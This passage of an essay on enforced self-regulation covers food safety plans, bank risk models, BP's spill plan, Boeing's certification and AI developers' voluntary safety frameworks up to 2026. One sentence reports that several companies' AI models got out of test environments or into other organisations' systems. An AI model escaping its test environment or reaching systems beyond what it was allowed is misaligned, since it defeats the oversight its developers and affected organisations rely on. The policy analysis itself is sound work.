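American meat and poultry plants must also write their own plans. Under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), each plant identifies the production steps that can prevent contamination, sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it stayed within the limit. The Department of Agriculture issued the rule in 1996. It applied to the largest plants from January 1998 and to the smallest from January 2000.

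Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* used food safety as one of three case studies to argue that compulsory planning can work. Case studies can explain how a rule changes what a plant does, but they can't measure how much illness it prevents. The department's own tests give a rough idea of the effect on contamination. They found salmonella on about 20 per cent of chicken carcasses before the rule and about 11 per cent in the large plants' first year under it.

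The improvement cannot be attributed to the plans alone, because the same rule set a maximum rate of salmonella for each type of product and the department began testing plants against it. In Braithwaite's terms, the plants had to write plans and meet something close to a legislated minimum, and the government also inspected them daily. The improvement also did not last. By 2005 the department was finding salmonella on about 16 per cent of chicken carcasses, although every plant still had to have a plan. The department designed these tests to check individual plants, not to estimate a national rate, so the figures from different years are only roughly comparable.

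### When promises lead to better behaviour

Compulsory planning seems to do better than voluntary codes, but the studies above can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of inspectors and penalties. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined inspections and threats directly in a study of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had used an EPA policy that reduces fines for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. Using the policy implied a promise to keep doing so, and Short and Toffel asked which facilities kept that promise.

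Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful where firms were already inclined to obey the law, but could not replace ordinary enforcement.

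The finding on threats is a problem for a model in which every firm writes rules because it will be punished if it doesn't. A manager who promises self-policing while facing a fine may mainly want to placate the agency. But a threatened facility may differ from others in ways its past record doesn't show, such as having a new problem that its managers don't know how to fix. The facilities were also promising to follow the government's rules rather than their own, so the study does not test whether writing a rule makes a firm more willing to keep it.

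The finding on inspections supports the audits and spot checks in Braithwaite's scheme, but it raises doubts about his plan to inspect companies less once they had effective compliance groups. If companies keep their promises partly because someone is watching, an agency that cuts inspections too far may weaken the self-policing it relies on. It is still unclear whether auditing the compliance group is as effective as inspecting the factory.

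Enforcement also seems to have contributed to the clean-up of the Charles River in Boston, which looked like a success for planning. The EPA set a goal of cleaning up the river and encouraged local managers to work towards it, and the water became much cleaner. According to Coglianese and Nash, the economists Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson found that the goal also led to more focused inspections and enforcement, and argued that these played a major role in the improvement.

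A voluntary programme for metal-finishing shops shows how easily supporters can overrate such schemes. About 300 firms joined the EPA's Strategic Goals Program after it began in 1998, and they could show that they had cut pollution since 1992. Jason Scott Johnston, a law professor, found that many of the cuts came before the programme began. The programme's own effect was limited at best, although it helped spread information about preventing pollution.

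### Small food businesses, railways and mines

Fieldwork can show what happens to a rule between the office that writes it and the person who is supposed to follow it, whereas statistical studies compare results from outside the firm.

Fairman and Yapp studied small British food businesses in *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (2005). Under food law, owners were supposed to identify and control the hazards in their own kitchens. Most instead waited for an inspector to tell them what was wrong, did what the inspector asked, and then believed they were complying until the next visit. In practice, an inspector who came only occasionally made the decisions that the law had left to these businesses.

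This supports Braithwaite's decision to keep direct government inspection for small firms and offer them ready-made rules. Coglianese and Nash thought large multinational companies could often run elaborate management systems, but small and medium-sized ones, or any firm with narrow profit margins, probably could not. Firm size also affects the case for having the agency approve a firm's own rules. An owner who has never thought about hazards is unlikely to write a good first draft, and may wait for the agency to correct it.

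British Rail, which ran almost all of Britain's railways before privatisation, was large enough to have specialist safety staff. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 required it to write a safety policy and allowed its workers to have safety representatives with legal rights. A government inspectorate oversaw the railway. For *Regulation and Risk* (2001), the sociologist Bridget Hutter interviewed people throughout the company, from senior managers to track workers. She found that knowledge of the law and of the company's own safety arrangements was uneven and generally weaker further down the hierarchy, so the workers most at risk of being hit by a train often knew the least about these protections.

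In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Gunningham and Sinclair studied Australian mining companies whose headquarters had put real effort into safety systems. Even within one company, some mines took up the systems and others did not. Where workers and site managers distrusted the people above them, they treated audits and incident reports as a ritual, completing the forms headquarters wanted but working much as before. Workers also have good reason not to report incidents if they expect management to use the reports to assign blame.

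Interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and researchers may choose mines or companies because they have an interesting problem. But the mining study identifies a weakness that an agency would have trouble detecting, because an official who reads the rules and audits the paperwork could find everything in order at a mine where nobody uses the system. Braithwaite's spot inspections would make the agency more likely to notice if inspectors talked to miners as well as reading their forms.

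The schemes differed in which elements of the model they had.

| Study | Scheme | Main elements present | Main elements missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care | Targets that firms set for themselves | Legal duty to write, legislated minimum, approval, government audit, punishment |
| Bennear | State planning laws | Duty to write | Independent compliance group, duty to report overruled advice; in Massachusetts, any duty to follow the plan |
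| Department of Agriculture tests | Meat and poultry hazard plans | Duty to write, minimum standard, government inspection | Approval in advance, independent compliance group, duty to report overruled advice |
| Short and Toffel | EPA policy on self-reported violations | Internal checks, government inspection | Firm-written rules, approval, duty to report overruled advice |
| Fairman and Yapp | Small British food businesses | Duty to identify and control hazards, government inspection | Approval, independent compliance group |
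| Hutter | British Rail | Duty to write a safety policy, worker representatives, government inspection | Approval of the policy, duty to report overruled advice |
| Gunningham and Sinclair | Australian mines | Company safety systems, internal audits, government inspection | Duty to report overruled advice |

### Coverage, commitment and cost

Braithwaite claimed that rules written by firms would cover more hazards than rules written by government. Responsible Care gives this some support, since its codes extended beyond the factory to how companies chose suppliers and advised customers. But its members did not reduce their emissions faster than other firms. Bennear's result is better evidence, because the planning laws led factories to make changes that no regulation had specified. Wider coverage seems to do little good unless a law makes firms look for hazards.

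The evidence supports less strongly the claim that firms will be committed to rules they wrote themselves. Members of Responsible Care did no better than non-members, even though they chose their own targets. Commitment at the mining companies' headquarters did not extend to all of their mines. Braithwaite may have been right that people are committed to rules they write, but most of the people bound by a company's rules did not write them. Consulting workers before proposing a rule, as the firm does in his slaughterhouse example, would build more commitment than issuing a rulebook from headquarters.

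Firms also differ in how much they care about the environment before they adopt a management system. Coglianese and Nash describe Robert Kagan's research on pulp and paper mills in four countries, which sorted managers into five types, from "true believers" who went beyond the law to "environmental laggards" who resisted even complying with it. Mills with more committed managers polluted less. This leaves open whether a management system improves a firm or whether good managers tend to adopt one. A consultant at the Harvard conference thought companies got better results from systems they wanted than from systems pressed on them.

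A survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities suggests that pressure from customers can still improve some aspects of environmental performance. Richard Andrews and colleagues compared facilities that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it with facilities that had no such system and no such demand. Managers in the first group reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but not in other areas. The comparison relies on managers' own reports, and managers who have just installed an expensive system may be inclined to see improvements.

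Braithwaite's claim about cost has hardly been tested, because few of the schemes required an agency to approve each firm's rules, which would be the largest new expense for government. The cost to firms is not trivial. One participant at the Harvard conference estimated that the paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. The hours average less than seven a year for each of the more than 15,000 chemical facilities in a study of accidents that Paul Kleindorfer presented there. But the two estimates together imply a cost of hundreds of dollars per hour, so either the dollar figure includes much more than managers' time or one of the estimates is wrong.

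Coglianese and Nash argued that researchers should compare the net benefits of such schemes with those of conventional regulation. They expected planning requirements to be a useful addition to environmental law but too unreliable to be its main tool. None of the schemes they reviewed included a duty to report overruled advice. Braithwaite relied on that duty to make internal inspectors effective against unwilling managers, and self-regulation had the least effect on such managers in these studies.

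## Approved company rules that failed: banks, oil drilling and aircraft

Those studies offer little evidence on how well official approval works. But banks need official approval for the models they use to measure their own risk. Offshore oil companies have needed it for their spill plans, and aircraft makers need it for their designs. In all three industries, officials approved something that later failed badly.

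### Banks that measure their own trading risk

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors or lenders. It absorbs losses, so a bank with more capital can survive a worse year. Banks tend to hold less than regulators want, partly because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so other people bear some of the losses.

An international agreement in 1988 sorted banks' assets into a few broad groups and required the same capital for everything in a group. Banks could therefore raise their returns by choosing the riskiest assets in each group. In April 1993 the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body, proposed a standard method for measuring possible losses from trading. The banks asked to use their own models instead, and the committee agreed. The American version of the scheme, *Risk-Based Capital Standards*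 (Federal Register, 1996), required every bank with a significant exposure to such losses to use its own model.

A bank builds a risk model to fit its own business, a supervisor approves it, and the model's results determine how much capital the law requires the bank to hold. This resembles Braithwaite's proposal to require companies to write their own rules.

Each day, the model estimates how much the bank could lose by the next day. The estimate, known as value at risk, should be high enough that losses exceed it on only 1 trading day in 100. The bank converts this to a ten-day estimate, usually by multiplying it by the square root of 10, and then multiplies the result by at least 3 to get its required capital. A bank with a daily estimate of $10 million would have a ten-day estimate of about $32 million and, with a multiplier of 3, need about $95 million of capital.

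A bank can hold less capital by making its estimate too low. To discourage this, the committee introduced a back-test, described in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, the bank compares its daily estimates for the past year with what it gained or lost. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct estimate about 2.5 times. Each such loss is called an exception, and five or more can raise the multiplier.

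| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the estimate covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers only 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | Under 0.1% | 22.1% |

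No threshold for exceptions can reliably distinguish a bad model from a good one that had bad luck. A correct model has about an 11 per cent chance of reaching the yellow zone, while a model that covers only 97 per cent of days has a 13 per cent chance of staying below it. The committee therefore let supervisors use their judgement in the yellow zone, but required the bank to prove that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase is normally automatic.

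Suppose a bank's correct estimate is $10 million, but it reports $8.1 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, the lower figure covers about 97 per cent of days. Its required capital falls from $95 million to $77 million, but it can expect seven or eight exceptions over the next year. Its multiplier then rises to an average of about 3.6 across all the outcomes in the table, which brings its average required capital to about $93 million.

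The higher multiplier therefore only raises the bank's capital to roughly what it should have held from the start, because the committee aimed for increases large enough to return a weak model to the 99 per cent standard. The bank keeps the benefit of having held too little capital in the earlier year. A supervisor can also investigate the bank or forbid it to use the model. Without those threats, the back-test does little to deter banks from producing low estimates, although it corrects them afterwards.

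Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for signs that banks deliberately made their estimates too low. They used 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013 on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher estimate but not have more exceptions, so the number of exceptions should not depend on how much capital the bank has.

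When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. The average was 0.54. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions in each quarter, so a general market panic alone cannot explain the result. Low capital makes new capital more expensive to raise, so a bank has more reason to put off needing it.

Begley and colleagues also compared banks just below and just above the line between the green and yellow zones. Those just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below. A bank just below the line has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a bank just above it has already incurred many of the costs. The researchers argued that model quality was unlikely to change sharply at that point. But a fifth exception can be a sign that a model has stopped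 working, so bad models may account for part of the gap.

The estimates were most misleading during the financial crisis. A correct model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, so their estimates in those calm years were, if anything, too cautious. From 2007 to 2009, the banks averaged 1.52. The link between low capital and exceptions was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

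The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision has since marked its 1996 standard as superseded, but bankers still dispute what exceptions mean. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR breaches* reported that the Federal Reserve had required JP Morgan to hold more capital after the bank had too many exceptions. Bankers blamed the exceptions on market volatility caused by tariffs.

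In this case, the audit found the problem late and the penalty was weak. But trading is unusually well suited to this kind of audit, because every estimate can be checked against the market by the next day. Nobody can count exceptions each year to check estimates of the risk of a deep-sea blowout or of the catastrophes that AI developers' safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

### German banks' loan models

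From 2007, a new international agreement let banks use their own models for ordinary loans as well. A bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and the lower the probability, the less capital it needs. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data applied to use models, but those banks made about half of the loans.

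To get approval, a bank had to submit a plan, show that it had used each model internally for at least three years, and pass an examination. Supervisors withheld approval until they were satisfied with the model. The bank then had to check every approved model once a year and adjust it if its predictions did not match actual defaults.

Supervisors approved models gradually, so the same bank had some loans under approved models and others under models still awaiting approval. Banks estimated default probabilities for both groups of loans, but the estimates reduced their required capital only once supervisors had approved the model. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups from 2008 to 2012.

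| | Loans under approved models | Loans awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated the risk of loans for which a lower estimate reduced their required capital, and slightly overestimated the risk of the others. The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig also looked at companies that had loans from two banks at once, only one of them under an approved model. For the same company in the same year, the risk estimate under the approved model was 22 to 29 per cent lower. For a typical loan, that reduced the required capital by at least about an eighth.

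The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average predicted default rate was 0.06 per cent and the actual rate was 0.53 per cent, about nine times as high. Banks had to hold €1.90 of capital for every €100 of these loans that were unsecured, but would have had to hold €6.10 at the actual default rate. Using actual default rates for all the loans under approved models would have raised the capital required by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

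The higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were risky, because a bank that thought its borrowers were unusually safe would have little reason to charge them more. A more innocent explanation is that a bank whose model underestimates a company's risk will offer it better terms and win its business. This may have contributed, but it does not fit the higher rates well. Behn and his co-authors did not accuse the banks of fraud.

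The approved models were slightly better than those still awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. The largest errors were in loans that banks made after the new rules took effect. Banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing loans after approval, a change that supervisors would probably have noticed. A model's inputs include judgements, such as how good a company's managers are, and a bank can leave out unfavourable ones without changing the model. If banks did this, the supervisors approved a sound formula but had little control over how it was used.

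Both approval and audit therefore failed, although the supervisors had done a lot of work on each model. They examined the models one at a time, which made a bias harder to detect, and they did not see the interest rates. The researchers used data from Germany's central bank to compare what different banks reported about the same company, and this showed the pattern. An agency that approves each firm's rules separately could miss a problem that would be obvious if it compared them.

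Models were also too expensive for smaller banks. After the new rules took effect, banks that used models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that did not. Braithwaite expected small firms to need simpler rules, but here the simpler rules put them at a disadvantage. The extra lending may have benefited some borrowers, but the study did not compare this benefit with the greater risk to the banks.

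### BP's approved spill plan

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the worst offshore oil spill in American history. The federal government had approved BP's plan for dealing with spills. The oil spill plans that Braithwaite described in 1982 had lacked government approval.

The plan for the Gulf was 582 pages long. According to the news agency AP, the plan listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals as sensitive wildlife, though none of them live near the Gulf. The plan was dated 2009 but named a professor who had died in 2005 as a national wildlife expert, and it gave several wrong telephone numbers.

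The plan's omissions were more serious. PEER, a campaign group, pointed out in its press release *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that the plan contained nothing about coping with a deepwater blowout, in which oil and gas escape uncontrollably from a well. The well leaked for 87 days. The Denver Post (2010) reported that BP had calculated a worst-case spill of up to 30 days, with a 20 per cent chance of oil reaching sensitive parts of the Louisiana coast.

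PEER suspected that no regulator had seriously read the plan. That is a guess, but it is hard to see how a careful reader could have approved a list of Gulf wildlife that included walruses. People without engineering expertise could spot the mistake, and Rick Steiner, a marine biologist, was criticising the list in the press less than seven weeks after the explosion. If Gulf biologists or fishing groups had commented on the plan before approval, they might well have caught the mistake.

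Staff of the commission President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster found that neither BP nor the government had been ready to stop the leak. Apart from drilling a relief well, which takes a long time, BP had "no available, tested technique to stop a deepwater blowout", according to a passage quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010). The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's efforts. One compared the experience to standing in a hurricane. These employees were responding to the emergency rather than reviewing plans, but their small number suggests that the agency had little expertise available.

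The same staff report found that BP had rapidly developed new technology to contain the oil and that the government had established effective oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, government praised for inventive response to oil spill* (2010). These findings make the earlier approval harder to excuse, because if BP's engineers could develop the equipment during an emergency, the agency could have asked for at least some of it before BP drilled the well.

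The main failure with the spill plan was its approval, but a better plan would not have prevented the explosion. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* quoted the commission's conclusion that identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean caused the blowout. The commission thought these mistakes revealed failures in risk management so systematic that they cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry. The companies' internal checks had therefore failed before anyone needed the spill plan.

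The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended a new, independent agency to review safety and environmental risks. For drilling in the Arctic, it also wanted companies to demonstrate that they had the technical and financial means to carry out their response plans. Requiring a demonstration is stricter than approving a plan on paper, since a company can list equipment that doesn't work or that it doesn't have.

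### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The pilots of the Indonesian flight counteracted the software more than 20 times before they lost control.

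The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, relying partly on Boeing employees called authorized representatives, who checked on the agency's behalf whether the aircraft's systems met FAA requirements. They resembled the inspectors in Braithwaite's compliance group, because the company employed them to find problems in its own work. But they also did part of the approval work, which Braithwaite had left to government.

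*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) described several cases in which authorized representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, in which they interviewed about two dozen people and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. According to the trade publication AirInsight, one authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

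Boeing was competing with Airbus, its European rival, and made extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the aircraft on schedule. In its preliminary findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) listed production pressure on Boeing's employees as a danger to safety. A representative who delayed the project on the regulator's behalf still depended on Boeing for a salary.

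Telling the FAA about a danger might not have been enough, because a representative could have convinced an FAA engineer only for the engineer's manager to side with Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reported the finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In a survey, FAA employees said they believed their management was more concerned with helping the industry achieve its goals. Both the independence of the company's inspectors and the agency's approval had failed.

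Braithwaite's duty to report overruled advice addresses the representatives' silence, but it might not have covered every case. Boeing sometimes failed to investigate a concern thoroughly rather than rejecting it. If the duty applies only when management refuses a recommendation, managers can avoid it by never answering. A deadline for answering would close that gap.

Boeing also withheld an important test result from its customers and the FAA without breaking any reporting rule. In the test, the company's own pilot took about 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, a delay that would have been catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee's staff saw this as a strong reason to require disclosure, Business Jet Traveler reported.

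One party's staff wrote the report, and its charge that the industry had captured the FAA is a judgement about motives as well as events. Other failures contributed to the crashes. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew regained control of the same aircraft by switching off power to part of its tail, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. If they are right, the regulations were inadequate, and stricter checks on whether Boeing followed them would not have been enough.

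### Cosmetic compliance or an incomplete model

Before any of these failures came to light, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec had criticised compliance programmes more broadly. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she argued that American law increasingly reduced companies' liability if they had such programmes, although there was little evidence that the programmes prevented misconduct. Courts and regulators can easily see that a company has a code of conduct and a compliance office, but not whether either reduces misconduct. Companies therefore have a reason to spend money on looking compliant. As a result, the law deters too little misconduct, and companies spend money on programmes that don't work.

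BP's spill plan fits this charge closely. It was long enough to look thorough and it satisfied the regulator, but it was of little use in the emergency it was meant for. The other cases fit less well. German banks' models did sort good borrowers from bad, though their risk estimates were too low. At least one of Boeing's representatives found and raised problems. The banks and Boeing had real expertise, but their regulators did not get the full benefit of it.

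Defenders of enforced self-regulation can reply that none of these regimes matched the model Braithwaite proposed. None included the duty to report overruled advice. Boeing's representatives had divided loyalties, and the public had no chance to comment on banks' models before supervisors approved them. The reply is reasonable, but, like the defence of meta-regulation, it could be used to excuse almost any failure.

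A lack of money could also explain these failures. This is plausible for offshore drilling, where the regulator had very few people able to supervise BP. It is less convincing for German banks, because supervisors who had too few people to examine every model at once delayed approvals rather than approving models without proper scrutiny.

Behn and colleagues doubted that more supervisors would solve the problem, or that supervisors should write the models. They cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If an estimate of default risk determines how much capital a bank needs, the bank has a reason to change its lending and the model's inputs to lower the estimate, whoever designed the model. They thought simpler rules that left banks less discretion might work better.

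Regulators have since adopted both remedies to some extent. In 2017 the European Central Bank began more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models, with about 100 staff. International supervisors also agreed on a higher minimum for the default probabilities that banks may use, and a limit on how far a model can reduce required capital below the standard amount. In Braithwaite's terms, these two rules are stronger legislated minimums. They limit what a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, even if no supervisor notices. But a bank whose low risk estimates are accurate must also hold the extra capital, so it loses some of the benefit of rules made to fit its own business.

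## AI developers' voluntary safety codes, 2023 to 2026

When AI developers began to write safety codes in 2023, no law required them to, and no official had to approve the codes. German supervisors, by contrast, had to approve a bank's loan model before the bank could benefit from it.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

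The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

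Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted mainly of "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. If those safeguards were not ready, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

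Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy its safety framework. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how this "Race to the Top" works in recruitment. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he wrote, other companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But METR had introduced the idea earlier in 2023, and governments soon began asking for such documents, so imitation of Anthropic may be only part of the explanation.

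At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set themselves. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had counted twelve frameworks, and eight of the twenty companies still had none. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included them for halting its development.

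The White House returned to voluntary promises in September 2026, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. Six companies signed an accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. The internal team resembles Braithwaite's compliance group. But if management overrules the team, the team reports this to the company's own board instead of an agency, which Braithwaite considered the weaker option.

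### One danger in three frameworks

The three best-known frameworks all cover the danger that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with the second version of OpenAI's framework and the third version of Google DeepMind's, both from 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
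| Threshold | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model gives such people meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |
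| Test | None fixed in advance; the company sets out its evidence in a risk report every three to six months | Automated tests, with deeper studies by experts where needed | Early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
| Response | Safeguards at least as strong as the present ones, including filters on questions and answers, vetting of users who need exemptions, and protection against theft | No deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and security controls during development | Safeguards, and a written safety case that the company must accept before general release |
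| Who may change the text | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company |

The three thresholds describe roughly the same danger and are equally open to interpretation, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind at least use a fixed baseline. A model that gives a novice no more help than a competitor's model can still cross OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each developer could argue that its model added nothing to what was already available, and the danger could grow with every release without any model crossing a threshold.

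Anthropic uses a similar baseline, the best models of 2023, for its separate threshold on new kinds of weapon. But when it later decides whether to go ahead with a model, it may argue that the model adds little to the risk other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to protect its public mission.

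No existing test can reliably show whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, since answering questions about a pathogen is easier than growing one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

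At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate. The officer also approves decisions to deploy models, interprets the policy, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Employees can complain to another executive instead, and a board member must receive any complaint about the officer. These protections are useful, but Braithwaite wanted inspectors to be independent of the managers they inspected, and this officer would be inspecting decisions that he or she had approved. About once a year, an outside firm checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, without judging the results.

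### Scoring the companies against their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to check whether companies kept their White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. For example, the three indicators for the promise on model weights were whether the company described its cybersecurity for weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

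The researchers then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
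| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| All sixteen | 53.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent and Google at 76.7 per cent. (The paper's listed scores for the eight September signatories average about 43 per cent, so one of them is probably a misprint.) The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

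A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scores may therefore understate what companies did. Other features of the method inflate the scores. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92.2 per cent, but many companies received their points because they did not make models that generate sound or images. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it.

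The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it does not show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The earlier signatories may have scored higher because they already worked as the commitments described, the explanation the researchers favoured. King and Lenox avoided this problem by using the chemical industry's emissions register, but AI safety has no such register.

Vague promises were also hard to score. Companies had committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, and the researchers questioned whether such broad commitments meant anything. They recommended that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of success, and that companies publish a report on their actions six months later.

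### A company can rewrite its own promise

A company that controls the text of its code can avoid breaking a rule by changing the rule first. This is a greater weakness than vague wording because it affects even precise rules. Anthropic's policy is the clearest example, partly because Anthropic publishes old versions and explains its changes, which makes the policy easier to criticise. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

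Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In October 2024, it disclosed on its policy updates page that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The version of the policy it published that day extended the interval to six months. The old policy had also required a margin of safety, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this margin, and the new version dropped the requirement.

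Anthropic's reasons were sensible. It had found that the three-month deadline forced its staff to test often rather than well, and it did not think anyone could yet calculate the margin reliably. It reported these lapses itself, though outsiders would have had little chance of discovering them. Braithwaite wanted companies to be able to replace an outdated test quickly, so he would probably have welcomed some of the changes. Under his scheme, however, an agency would have had to agree that six months was enough.

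In May 2025 Anthropic first activated the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. The same month, it narrowed them by no longer requiring its security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing its models. It argued that someone trying to build a weapon was more likely to trick a publicly available model into helping than to steal one. That may be right, but Anthropic had written the standard itself and, when it was about to be bound by it, decided alone that part of it was unnecessary.

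The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's unconditional commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, confirms that the original policy committed the company to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

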